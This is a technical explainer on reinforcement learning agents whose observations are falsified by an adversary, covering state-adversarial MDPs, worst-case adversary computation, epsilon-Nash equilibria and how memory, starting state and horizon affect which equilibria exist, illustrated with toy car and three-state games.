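# Approximate equilibria between reinforcement learning agents and adversaries that falsify their observations

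## An agent whose observations are falsified

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and rewarding good results. The agent chooses each action based on what it observes, so an adversary who can alter its observations can influence its actions. Researchers treat the agent and the adversary as players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium of that game gives the agent a policy with the best possible worst case. Exact equilibria can rarely be found, and most of the work concerns approximate ones.

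Counterfeit satellite signals can mislead a car that steers by satellite positioning. If they shift its reading to the left, the car steers right to correct. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Drift with Devil*, from common lane and shoulder widths, that a sideways error of over 90 cm can put a self-driving car off the road, and one of over 2.4 m can put it in the oncoming lane. Much larger errors occur in practice. Hunt (2026) reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, as the US-Israeli strikes on Iran began. Some ships' displays placed them at airports or at a nuclear power plant, and an airline pilot described map positions up to a mile from the true flight path. The interference is meant for drones and missiles, not for the ships and aircraft it affected. The theory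 assumes a worse case, in which an adversary chooses every false reading to do one particular agent the most harm.

### The game, step by step

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. What the agent tries to maximise is the expected value of its return,

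$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s^t, a^t),$$

in which later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Some problems instead stop after a fixed number of steps, the horizon, and then $\gamma$ may equal 1.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds one item, $B$, to this list and defines a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP) as the tuple $(S, A, R, p, \gamma, B)$. For each true state $s$, the perturbation set $B(s)$ contains the states that the adversary may show the agent instead. One time step runs as follows.

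1. The environment is in a true state $s^t$. The adversary sees it and the agent does not.
2. The adversary picks a report $o^t$ from $B(s^t)$ and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent picks an action $a^t$ on the strength of the report.
4. The agent earns $R(s^t, a^t)$ and the adversary earns the negative of that. The next state $s^{t+1}$ follows from $p(\cdot \mid s^t, a^t)$.

Rewards and transitions depend on the true state, and the adversary influences them only through the agent's choice of action. $B(s)$ usually contains states close to $s$, such as positions within a sensor's plausible error. Without such a limit, the reports could be uninformative and the problem trivial.

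The players also have different records of the past. In the game studied in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026), the agent's record contains the reports and its own actions, while the adversary's contains the true states, the reports and the agent's actions. The agent's record leaves out rewards, since a car that could see its own reward could often work out where it really was. Both players know the initial distribution $b$, which gives the probability of each starting state.

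In a toy example, the car occupies one of seven cells, numbered −3 to 3 from left to right and each 30 cm wide. If it steps beyond either end, it leaves the road for good. It earns 1 per step in the centre cell, 0.5 in any other cell and nothing off the road, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At each step it can stay or move one cell left or right. The obvious policy moves towards the centre according to the reading, and with true readings from a central start it earns 10. Now suppose the adversary can report any cell on the road within $k$ cells of the truth. If $k$ is 1, 2 or 3, the adversary can move the car off centre and hold it there by reporting 0, which reduces the return to 5.5. If $k$ is 4, the adversary can report −1 four times in a row, which makes the car move right until it leaves the road with a return of about 2.2.

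### Why this is not ordinary noise, or an uncertain road

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) also hides the state from the agent, but each state produces observations with fixed probabilities, as a noisy sensor does. Random errors would push the toy car both ways, whereas the adversary's errors all push it right. An adversary can also adapt its reports to the agent's policy, which fixed probabilities cannot represent.

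In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent faces a POMDP when its adversary is fixed, meaning that it always treats the same state in the same way. They tested this on a small grid with traps, where the adversary could report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true one. An agent whose policy was optimal under honest reports repeatedly ran into a trap. A standard POMDP solver then found a controller with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward against the same adversary. No neural network was involved, so the original failure came from the policy itself. The new controller was computed for this one adversary and has no guarantee against others.

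In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but an opponent usually called nature picks the transition probabilities from an allowed set so as to hurt the agent. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone with a dented blade, which causes an unknown but constant drift, flying in wind, which causes a changing one. Both change how the drone actually moves, whereas in an SA-MDP the environment behaves as usual and only the agent's observation is wrong. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state, and the opponent's actions change it directly.

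Robust POMDPs, which combine hidden states with uncertain transitions, come closest, and the difference is partly in how the problem is written. Bovy and colleagues showed that a robust POMDP with uncertain observations can be rewritten as one with a fixed observation rule by, in effect, making the latest observation part of the state. For goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a danger, *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common class of robust POMDPs and partially observable stochastic games, which are games over changing states that the players may not fully see, can each be converted into the other. Such equivalences hold only if the conversion preserves what each player sees and when each player moves. Bovy and colleagues found that changing which player moves first, or whether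 nature must stick to its earlier choices, can change the best value the agent can obtain.

### Best responses and equilibria

$V(b; \pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the agent's expected return when the starting state is drawn from $b$, the agent plays $\pi_1$ and the adversary plays $\pi_2$. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary's payoff is $-V$. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. The robust value of an agent policy $\pi_1$ is its expected return against the adversary's best response, $\min_{\pi_2} V(b; \pi_1, \pi_2)$.

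On the toy road with $k = 4$, the centring policy has a robust value of about 2.2 from the centre cell. Never steering has a robust value of 10 from the same cell, because only steering moves the car. Robust values depend on where play starts, though, and from cell 1 never steering has a robust value of only 5.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other's stays put. For a zero-sum game this is the same thing as a saddle point, a pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ whose return, written $V^*$ for short, satisfies the following for all $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$:

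$$V(b; \pi_1, \pi_2^*) \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; V(b; \pi_1^*, \pi_2).$$

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium relaxes each side by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$V(b; \pi_1, \pi_2^*) \le V(b; \pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_1,$$

$$V(b; \pi_1^*, \pi_2) \ge V(b; \pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi_2.$$

The agent can do worse by committing to a policy before the adversary does. If the agent publishes its policy and the adversary then replies, the agent can secure $\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} V$. If the adversary publishes first, the agent gets $\min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} V$, which is at least as large. For example, in a game where the adversary chooses which side of a coin to lay face down, the agent might win 1 for naming that side and 0 otherwise. If both must choose a definite side, the agent gets 0 when it commits first and 1 when the adversary does. If both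 can randomise, each can commit to a fair toss, and the agent's expected payoff is 1/2 whoever commits first. A player who randomises commits only to the probabilities and keeps the outcome of the toss private until the move.

Max-min and min-max are equal whenever a saddle point exists. By the right-hand inequality, $\pi_1^*$ guarantees the agent at least $V^*$, so max-min is at least $V^*$. By the left-hand inequality, no agent policy earns more than $V^*$ against $\pi_2^*$, so min-max is at most $V^*$. Since max-min never exceeds min-max, both equal $V^*$, which is the value of the game, $v$. The agent's guarantee is therefore the same whether it commits first or both sides choose their policies at once. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that SA-MDPs with finitely many states and actions have saddle points when $b$ is fixed and both players may use everything they have seen, although a single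 policy that is best from every starting state need not exist.

A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its robust value falls below $v$. In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, the exploitability of the agent's policy $\pi_1^*$ is at most $2\epsilon$. The second relaxed inequality implies that the robust value of $\pi_1^*$ is at most $\epsilon$ below the return of the pair. Some agent policy earns at least $v$ against $\pi_2^*$, so the first inequality implies that the pair's return is at most $\epsilon$ below $v$.

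### What a policy may depend on

A stationary policy applies one rule at every time step, and the rule looks only at the current observation (for the adversary, at the current true state). A Markovian policy also looks only at the current observation or state, but its rule may change with the time step. A history-dependent policy may use the player's whole record, which for the agent at step $n$ is

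$$h_1^n = (o^0, a^0, o^1, a^1, \ldots, a^{n-1}, o^n).$$

Each class contains the one before it, and the last is far larger. With seven possible reports and three actions, a stationary policy specifies what to do in 7 cases, and a Markovian policy over ten steps does so in 70. A policy that depends on the full history must cover $7^{10} \times 3^9$ possible histories, more than five trillion, at the tenth step alone.

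Some papers use "Markovian" for policies that are also stationary. Zhang and colleagues in 2020 defined a policy as one fixed map from states to action probabilities, which makes it stationary, but called the set of such policies Markovian. Kaplowitz and colleagues write "Markovian (memoryless)" for policies of the same kind. The difference matters most when the horizon is fixed, since a driver with two steps left may have good reason to respond to a reading differently from one with two hundred. The meaning of a reported gap between "Markovian" and history-dependent play therefore depends on whether the simpler policy could depend on the time step.

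On the toy road, a stationary centring policy keeps moving right when the adversary keeps reporting −1. A policy with memory can detect that the reading has stayed the same after several moves to the right, which would never happen if the readings were true. But memory is not enough if the car starts in cell 1 and the adversary subtracts 4 from the true position each time. The agent then reads −3, −2, −1 as it drives off the right-hand edge, and it would have read the same if it had started in cell −3 with true readings. No policy can tell the two cases apart from the record. The agent can only form a belief, a probability distribution over the true states given its history and the adversary's strategy, and that belief starts from the initial distribution.

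### From attacks to computed equilibria

The subject grew out of image recognition, where researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested such changes on agents trained to play four Atari games by three different algorithms. Shifting each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range often cut the score by half or more, even though the altered picture was identical to the original once rounded to 8-bit values. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) independently reported similar weaknesses in agents playing Pong.

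Those agents are long outdated, but a flaw in the early attacks is still of interest. Many disturbed the agent's current choice of action without regard to where the new action would lead. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) sorts the attacks into those that disturb every step, those that disturb selected steps, and those that steer the agent towards a chosen action. It uses a small grid to show that disturbing every step can miss the worst outcome, because the path to that outcome sometimes begins with the agent's own best move.

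Researchers were treating falsified observations as a game by 2018. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Observer Design in Autonomous Systems under Cyber Attacks*, Gupta and Yang (2018) set an adversary that corrupts sensor readings against an observer that tries to reconstruct the true state for a fixed controller. Their motivating example was the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice corrupted its airspeed readings. They proved that if neural networks can match the payoff of every strategy to within $\epsilon$, some pair of networks forms a $3\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium, though their training procedure may not converge to it. The SA-MDP followed in 2020, but its analysis covered only stationary adversaries. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary itself by reinforcement learning, alternating its training with the agent's. In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues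 recast the SA-MDP as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, in which one player sees everything and the other sees only its own actions and observations, and gave the first algorithm to compute approximate equilibria between history-dependent players.

Anyone who wants a robust policy must first specify the game, including $B(s)$, $b$ and the horizon, because a guarantee against too weak an adversary is of little use. The next step, finding the worst adversary for a given policy, is comparatively easy. Choosing how much memory to allow each player is harder, because it affects both whether an equilibrium exists and how much computation it takes to find one. A small game can then be solved to within a known error, but a large one requires learning an approximate solution, and the resulting policy needs testing against new adversaries trained to defeat it.

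## Computing the worst adversary for a fixed policy

Finding the worst adversary for a fixed agent policy is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because only one policy is unknown instead of two. If the agent always responds to a given report in the same way, the adversary can treat the agent as part of the environment. The adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP, and solving it gives both the worst adversary for the agent's policy and that policy's robust value.

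### The adversary's decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues constructed this MDP for a stationary agent policy $\pi_1$, where $\pi_1(a \mid o)$ is the probability of action $a$ after report $o$. Its states are the true states of the environment, and its actions are the reports. When the adversary sends report $o$ in state $s$, the agent draws an action based on $o$, and the environment responds to that action from $s$. The next state is therefore $s'$ with probability

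$$\hat p(s' \mid s, o) = \sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid o)\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of what the agent can expect to earn in that step:

$$\hat R(s, o) = -\sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid o)\, R(s, a).$$

On the toy road with $k = 4$, suppose the car is in cell 2 and the adversary reports −1. The centring policy moves the car right, so the next state is cell 3 and the adversary's reward is −0.5.

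The adversary must also choose its reports from $B(s)$. The simplest way to ensure this is to remove all other reports from its action set. Zhang and colleagues instead allow every report but give the forbidden ones a reward $C$ so low that no later gain can make up for it. With the agent's rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, any $C$ below −10 works, since −10 is the worst total the adversary can get with permitted reports.

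The calculation requires full knowledge of $\pi_1$ and the environment. An adversary without that knowledge can still learn the same attack by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this only requires running the agent, without access to its internals.

### The evaluation algorithm

Let $\underline{V}(s)$ be the robust value of $\pi_1$ when play starts in state $s$. To find it, Zhang and colleagues use a Bellman operator, a rule that takes a table of values, one for each state, and computes a new table by looking one step ahead:

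$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{o \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi_1(a \mid o) \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here the agent's response is fixed and the adversary minimises over reports, whereas in an ordinary MDP the agent would maximise over actions.

The operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two tables closer together. Suppose two tables differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a given state and report, the rewards and probabilities in the formula are the same for both tables, so the results differ only through the discounted future values, by at most $\gamma d$. Since this holds for every report, the minima over reports also differ by at most $\gamma d$. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, the operator therefore leaves exactly one table unchanged, namely $\underline{V}$, and applying it repeatedly to any starting table converges to $\underline{V}$.

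The algorithm applies the operator one state at a time.

1. Set $V(s) = 0$ for every state and choose a small tolerance.
2. Start a sweep through the states by setting $\Delta$, the largest change so far, to 0.
3. At each state $s$, save the old value $V(s)$ as $v_0$ and set $v$ to infinity.
4. For each report $o$ in $B(s)$, compute the sum in the formula above, and replace $v$ with the result if the result is smaller.
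5. Store $v$ as the new $V(s)$, and raise $\Delta$ to $|v_0 - V(s)|$ if that is larger.
6. After the last state, stop if $\Delta$ is below the tolerance. Otherwise, start another sweep.

The report that gives the minimum in each state is the worst adversary's choice there.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the initial error is at most 10, and 66 sweeps are enough to bring it below 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy can take 917 sweeps. If the sweeps stop once no value changes by more than a set tolerance, the remaining error can be up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that tolerance, or nine times when $\gamma = 0.9$.

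### Why the adversary needs no memory

In an ordinary MDP, some stationary deterministic policy is always optimal, even among policies that use the full history. The same must hold for the adversary here. Randomising cannot help it, because the average result of several reports is never lower than the result of the most damaging one. Memory cannot help it either, because a stationary agent responds to a report in the same way whatever came before, so two histories that end in the same true state leave the adversary with the same problem. Restricting the adversary to stationary policies, as the 2020 analysis does, therefore does not weaken it when the agent is also stationary.

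The same adversary is also worst for every initial distribution. Grand-Clément (2026) calls this property uniform optimality in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and the usual MDP algorithms find an adversary that has it. The initial distribution is needed only at the end, to compute the robust value as the average of $\underline{V}(s)$ weighted by $b(s)$.

With a fixed horizon, the best report can also depend on how many steps remain. One solution, which Grand-Clément describes for MDPs in general, is to make a separate copy of every state for each time step. A rule that depends on the time step then counts as a stationary one. The algorithm needs only a single pass, working backwards from the last step. This also works for an agent whose policy changes with the time step.

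### A two-state example

A car is either in its lane or on the shoulder, and it can drive straight or turn. Again $\gamma = 0.9$.

| True state | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Straight | 1 | Lane |
| Lane | Turn | 0.5 | Shoulder |
| Shoulder | Straight | 0.1 | Shoulder |
| Shoulder | Turn | 0 | Lane |

The policy is to drive straight when the report is "lane" and to turn when it is "shoulder". When the reports are accurate, this is the best policy in both states, with a value of 10 from the lane and $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from the shoulder. Now let $B(s)$ contain both states, so the adversary can always send either report. The table below shows the algorithm's updates. In each sweep, it updates the shoulder first and keeps the smaller of the two reports' values for each state.

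| Sweep | Shoulder, honest report | Shoulder, false report | Lane, honest report | Lane, false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0** | 0.1 | 1 | **0.5** |
| 2 | 0.45 | **0.1** | 1.45 | **0.59** |
| 3 | 0.531 | **0.19** | 1.531 | **0.671** |
| Limit | 1.26 | **1** | 2.26 | **1.4** |

The attack reduces the value from 10 to 1.4 in the lane and from 9 to 1 on the shoulder. The adversary falsifies the observation in both states, which gets the car to leave the lane and then keeps it on the shoulder. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm stops after 46 sweeps with values of about 1.392 in the lane and 0.991 on the shoulder, so the error on the shoulder is almost nine times the tolerance.

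In the first sweep, the honest report looks more harmful on the shoulder, because turning earns 0 and driving straight earns 0.1. By the second sweep, the lane has a positive estimated value for the agent, so the choice switches to the false report. An adversary that minimised only the immediate reward would be honest on the shoulder, and the car would keep returning to its lane. The agent would then get about 2.63 starting in the lane and 2.37 starting on the shoulder, roughly twice what it gets against the worst adversary.

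### Other kinds of attack

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to an adversary who can alter more than observations. It divides each time step into four subtimes, and the adversary can attack at each one.

1. The environment is in a state, and the adversary may change it to another.
2. The environment produces an observation, and the adversary may replace it.
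3. The agent chooses an action, and the adversary may substitute another before it takes effect.
4. The environment produces a reward, and the adversary may change it before the agent receives it.

The adversary's problem becomes an MDP if its state is enlarged to include whatever has happened so far within the step, first $s$, then $(s,o)$, then $(s,o,a)$ and finally $(s,o,a,r)$. The adversary can discard all of this when the next step begins. The set of permitted changes can depend on the enlarged state, and allowing no change at subtimes 1, 3 and 4 restricts the adversary to falsifying observations. Its goal may be to minimise the agent's reward or to make the agent act as some target policy would.

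Four moves now replace one, so the discount factor per move becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$, or about 0.974 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Because the reward comes only at the fourth subtime, every return is also multiplied by the constant $\gamma^{3/4}$, which doesn't change which attack is best. Kaplowitz and colleagues, who split each step in two, cancel the corresponding factor by dividing the rewards by $\sqrt{\gamma}$.

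The number of enlarged states grows roughly with the product of the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. An ordinary MDP solver can therefore compute the best attack in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values or the adversary cannot change them, although the agent's side of the problem is much harder.

McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with a horizon of 20 steps. The agent starts in the top-left corner and earns 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner and 1 for each further step it stays there. It loses 20 each time it enters a lava cell. The best policy without an attack earns 3, since the trip takes 18 moves. The adversary could act only in two regions, near the top-right and bottom-left corners, and the agent's path crossed one of them. False observations there led the agent into lava five times, reducing its return to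 −100. Replacing the agent's actions reduced the return to −160, while changing its true position reduced it to 0. A path that passes between the two regions avoids every attack and still earns 3.

### Agents with memory

The argument that the adversary needs no memory fails if the agent has memory, because the agent's response to a report may then depend on earlier reports. McMahan and colleagues handle this by adding the contents of the agent's memory to the adversary's state. If the toy car remembered its last three readings, the adversary would have to plan for $7^3 = 343$ possible memories in each of seven cells, or 2,401 combinations. The computation time remains polynomial in the size of the agent's policy, but only if that size is measured by a full table of histories and responses. For an agent that remembers everything, the table soon becomes too large to use.

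One can write a policy with memory more compactly as a finite-state controller, a set of nodes in which each node specifies an action and each observation determines the next node. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied such controllers under a somewhat different attack, which shifts the probability of each observation by at most $\delta$. They proved that an adversary with full memory needs to track only the true state and the controller's current node, and that its worst attack can be computed in polynomial time. By the same reasoning, one could calculate the robust value of the eight-state controller that Zhang and colleagues obtained in 2021, whose value had been computed against only one adversary.

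Assuming a memoryless adversary, which cannot use the agent's memory, can understate the danger to an agent with memory, and this weaker adversary's worst attack is harder to compute. In an example from Kraske and colleagues, a rover measures the grain size and then the texture of some sand before deciding whether to cross. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but the grains are actually large and angular, and the rover would get stuck. If the rover has read the size as large, the adversary's best attack is to make the texture read as smooth. If the rover has misread the size as small, the best attack is to make the texture read as angular. An adversary that knows the rover's current memory node can do both. One that doesn't must use the same probability of a smooth reading in both cases, so it can't optimize its attack separately for each node. Kraske and colleagues'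 method for the memoryless adversary can take exponential time, and it is not polynomial unless P = NP.

### A lower bound on the value of the game

The value of the game, $v$, is the highest robust value any agent policy can have, so the robust value of any single policy is a lower bound on $v$. This includes stationary policies, whose robust values are the same whether or not the adversary has memory. The bound depends on finding the worst adversary. A neural network trained to attack, the usual substitute in large environments, may be weaker and make the policy look safer than it is.

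The bound can also be loose. If the car in the two-state example is equally likely to start in the lane or on the shoulder, the policy above has a robust value of $(1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.2$. A policy that drives straight regardless of the report has a robust value of $(10 + 1)/2 = 5.5$, so $v$ is at least 5.5.

The most the agent can earn against any fixed adversary is an upper bound on the value of the game. Suppose the adversary always reports "lane", which gives the agent no information. Whether the car drives straight or turns, the two states remain equally likely, so the agent earns an average of 0.55 per step by driving straight and 0.25 by turning. No policy, with or without memory, can earn more than $0.55/(1-0.9) = 5.5$ against this adversary. The value of the game is therefore exactly 5.5, and the exploitability of the original policy is 4.3. This upper bound was easy to find because the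 reports carried no information. In general, finding the agent's best response to a fixed adversary requires solving a POMDP, which is much harder than computing the adversary's best response to a fixed agent.

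## Memory, starting state and horizon: which equilibria exist

The solution to the two-state car game assumed that the car was equally likely to start in the lane or on the shoulder. If both players know it starts on the shoulder, driving straight regardless of the report has a robust value of only 1. Turning once and then driving straight earns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, whatever the adversary reports. A stationary policy can't follow that rule, because the adversary can send the same report before and after the turn.

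The best policy can therefore depend on the starting state and on whether the agent has any memory, even just a count of the steps so far. Both also affect which equilibria exist. A three-state game that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020 is small enough to work out exactly.

### Three states and no best stationary policy

The agent has two actions, A1 and A2. A1 always leaves it where it is, and A2 moves it round a cycle.

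| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Reward 0, stay in S1 | Reward 1, move to S2 |
| S2 | Reward 1, stay in S2 | Reward 0, move to S3 |
| S3 | Reward 1, stay in S3 | Reward 0, move to S1 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward at every step adds up to 100. The adversary can report any of the three states at any time. (The transition table printed in the 2020 paper mislabels some of the moves and contradicts the values given with it. The rules above reproduce those values.)

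With honest reports, the best policy plays A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3. It earns 100 from any starting state, but its robust value is 0 from all of them. When the agent is in S1, the adversary reports S2, so the agent plays A1 and stays there without reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary reports S1, so the agent plays A2 and moves on without reward until it reaches S1. The same attack works against any policy that always answers one report with A1 and another with A2, as six of the eight deterministic policies do.

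The other two policies ignore the report, so the adversary cannot influence them. The same is true of a policy that plays A2 with a fixed probability.

| Policy | Robust value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| A2 with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A2 with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues used the first three rows to prove two theorems. One is that the agent may need to randomise, unlike in an ordinary MDP. No deterministic policy matches the even mix from all three states. (The even mix is not itself a good choice. Playing A2 with probability 0.1 is better from every state.)

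The other theorem is that there may be no stationary policy that is best from every state. Always playing A1 earns 100 from S2 and S3, so such a policy would have to earn 100 there too. If any report sometimes led it to play A2, the adversary could send that report in S2 or S3 and keep its earnings below 100, so it would have to answer every report with A1. But it would then earn nothing from S1, where the even mix earns 50.

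### Memory does not remove the conflict

The 2020 paper left open whether a policy with memory could be best from every state. In 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same game to prove that it can't.

1. Suppose some history-dependent policy is best from every state. It must have a robust value of 100 from S2 and from S3, which means earning a reward at every step, and a robust value of at least 50 from S1.
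2. Start in S1 with an adversary that reports honestly. The policy must play A2 with positive probability at some step, or it would earn nothing. Let $n$ be the first such step. Until then, the agent's record contains only reports of S1 and its own A1 actions.
3. Now start in S3, and let the adversary report S1 every time. The agent's record is the same as before, so it plays A1 until step $n$ and stays in S3.
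4. At step $n$ it plays A2 with positive probability, misses a reward and moves to S1. Its expected return from S3 is therefore below 100, which contradicts step 1.

The agent's loss can be small, and the proof does not show how large it is. If the adversary can misreport only S3, and only as S1, all four steps of the proof still hold. But the policy of trusting every report now has robust values of 100, 100 and 99, because a false report in S3 makes the agent move to S1, where reports are accurate, and it loses only a single reward.

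An adversary that can report any state can cause a large loss by always reporting S1. The size of the loss follows from comparing three copies of the game, one starting in each state, in which the agent takes the same actions. A1 leaves every copy in place and A2 moves every copy one place round the cycle, so the copies always occupy three different states. Together they earn 2 when the agent plays A1 and 1 when it plays A2, so their returns add up to at most $2/(1-0.99) = 200$. The same limit applies to the expected returns of a randomised policy. An agent that knew its starting state could earn 100 from each, or 300 in total. Every policy therefore falls at least 33.3 short from at least one starting state, so no policy is even approximately best for all three.

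A broken sensor that always read S1 would create the same difficulty without any adversary. In a POMDP, too, the best response to a given record usually depends on the initial distribution. An adversary can make a working sensor as useless as a broken one if $B(s)$ is large enough. The difficulty also depends on the rewards being hidden. An agent that could see them would play A1 once, conclude from a reward of 0 that it was in S1, and then play A2. That would earn 99 from S1 and 100 from the other states.

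### What a clock is worth

Suppose both players know the game starts in S1. The agent can play A2 once and A1 from then on. It earns a reward in S1, moves to S2 and earns a reward at every later step, for a total of 100. The adversary cannot reduce this total, because the agent ignores the reports. This policy is Markovian but not stationary. It needs only a clock, or one bit of memory recording whether the agent has moved yet.

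A stationary policy does much worse. If the adversary always reports S1, any stationary policy amounts to playing A2 with some fixed probability $q$. The values from the three states then satisfy

$$V_1 = q(1 + \gamma V_2) + (1-q)\gamma V_1,$$

$$V_2 = (1-q)(1 + \gamma V_2) + q\gamma V_3,$$

$$V_3 = (1-q)(1 + \gamma V_3) + q\gamma V_1.$$

With $D = 1 - \gamma(1-q)$ and $k = \gamma q / D$, the solution for S1 is

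$$V_1 = \frac{q + (1-q)(k + k^2)}{D\,(1 - k^3)}.$$

The agent waits a long time in S1 without reward if $q$ is small, and keeps leaving S2 and S3 if $q$ is large. The maximum is about 60.7, near $q = 0.1$. This is the highest robust value a stationary policy can have from S1, and playing A2 with probability 0.1 after every report achieves it.

That policy and the constant report form an equilibrium, to within rounding, if both players must be stationary. They no longer do if the agent can count steps, because it can then earn 100 against the same adversary. The gap between 60.7 and 100 comes entirely from counting steps, not from detecting false reports. Giving both players more memory can even lower the agent's value, as in a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues solve by hand.

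How much a clock helps depends on the initial distribution. The next table gives robust values for the policy of always playing A1 and for some policies that use a clock. In the last row, the agent secretly picks one of the other three policies at the start, each with probability 1/3.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 | Uniform start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |
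| A2 once, then A1 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 66.3 |
| A2 twice, then A1 | 99.0 | 0 | 99 | 66.0 |
| One of these at random | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

If all three starting states are equally likely, always playing A1 earns 66.7. No policy can do better against a constant report, because its returns from the three states sum to at most 200, so neither a clock nor any other memory helps in this case. If the agent doesn't know the initial distribution, the random choice in the last row guarantees about 66.3 from every state, close to the most any policy can guarantee from all three.

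The same reasoning solves the game for every initial distribution $b = (b_1, b_2, b_3)$. Against a constant report, the agent learns nothing as it goes along. Its best plan is to play A2 zero, one or two times, so that S1 becomes an unlikely place to be, and then play A1 forever. The value of the game is the best of the three results:

$$v(b) = \max\{\,100(1-b_1),\;\; b_1 + 99(1-b_3),\;\; b_1 + 0.99\,b_3 + 98.01(1-b_2)\,\}.$$

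The best plan and the constant report form an exact equilibrium. The adversary can use the constant report for every $b$, but the agent's plan has to change with $b$. For example, if S1 and S2 are equally likely, the agent should play A2 once, for a value of 99.5. If S1 and S3 are equally likely, it should play A2 twice, for a value of about 99.0.

The horizon also matters. Let $b = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$ and let the game last $N$ steps, with no discounting. Always playing A1 earns $0.6N$. Playing A2 first earns $0.4 + 0.7(N-1)$, because the agent gives up some immediate reward to make S1 less likely. The two totals are equal at $N = 3$. In shorter games the agent should always play A1, and in longer games it should play A2 first.

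### Why an equilibrium exists for a known initial distribution

An equilibrium always exists if the sets of states and actions are finite and both players know $b$ and can use their full histories. The proof by Kaplowitz and colleagues also requires every $B(s)$ to contain at least one report and each player to have perfect recall, meaning that its record contains all its past observations and actions.

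For a game of $N$ steps, the proof starts with complete plans, which fix one action for every history that a player might face, including histories that the plan itself would prevent. In a two-step version of the three-state game, the agent could face 3 histories at the first step and $3 \times 2 \times 3 = 18$ at the second. With two actions at each of these 21 histories, the agent has a large but finite number of plans, $2^{21}$ or about 2.1 million.

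If each player chooses a plan at random before play begins, the expected return is linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are fixed. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point for any finite zero-sum game of this form.

This saddle point consists of random choices between whole plans, whereas a history-dependent policy chooses one action at a time. Kuhn's theorem shows that if a player has perfect recall, then for every random choice between plans there is a history-dependent policy that produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whatever the opponent does. For example, the agent can reproduce the random choice in the last row of the table above by playing A2 at the first step with probability 2/3 and, if it did so, playing A2 again at the second step with probability 1/2. In every other case it plays A1. The agent must remember its own earlier actions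 to do this, so its record has to include them.

This argument doesn't cover stationary policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin once, to choose between always A1 and always A2, earns about 16.8 from S1. If it tosses the coin at every step, it earns 50. A stationary policy can't reproduce the single toss, because that requires remembering the result. The return also isn't linear in a stationary policy's probabilities. From S1 it is 0 at $q = 0$ and 33.67 at $q = 1$, but 60.7 at $q = 0.1$. Some games, including this one, still have an equilibrium in stationary policies, but the proof doesn't guarantee one.

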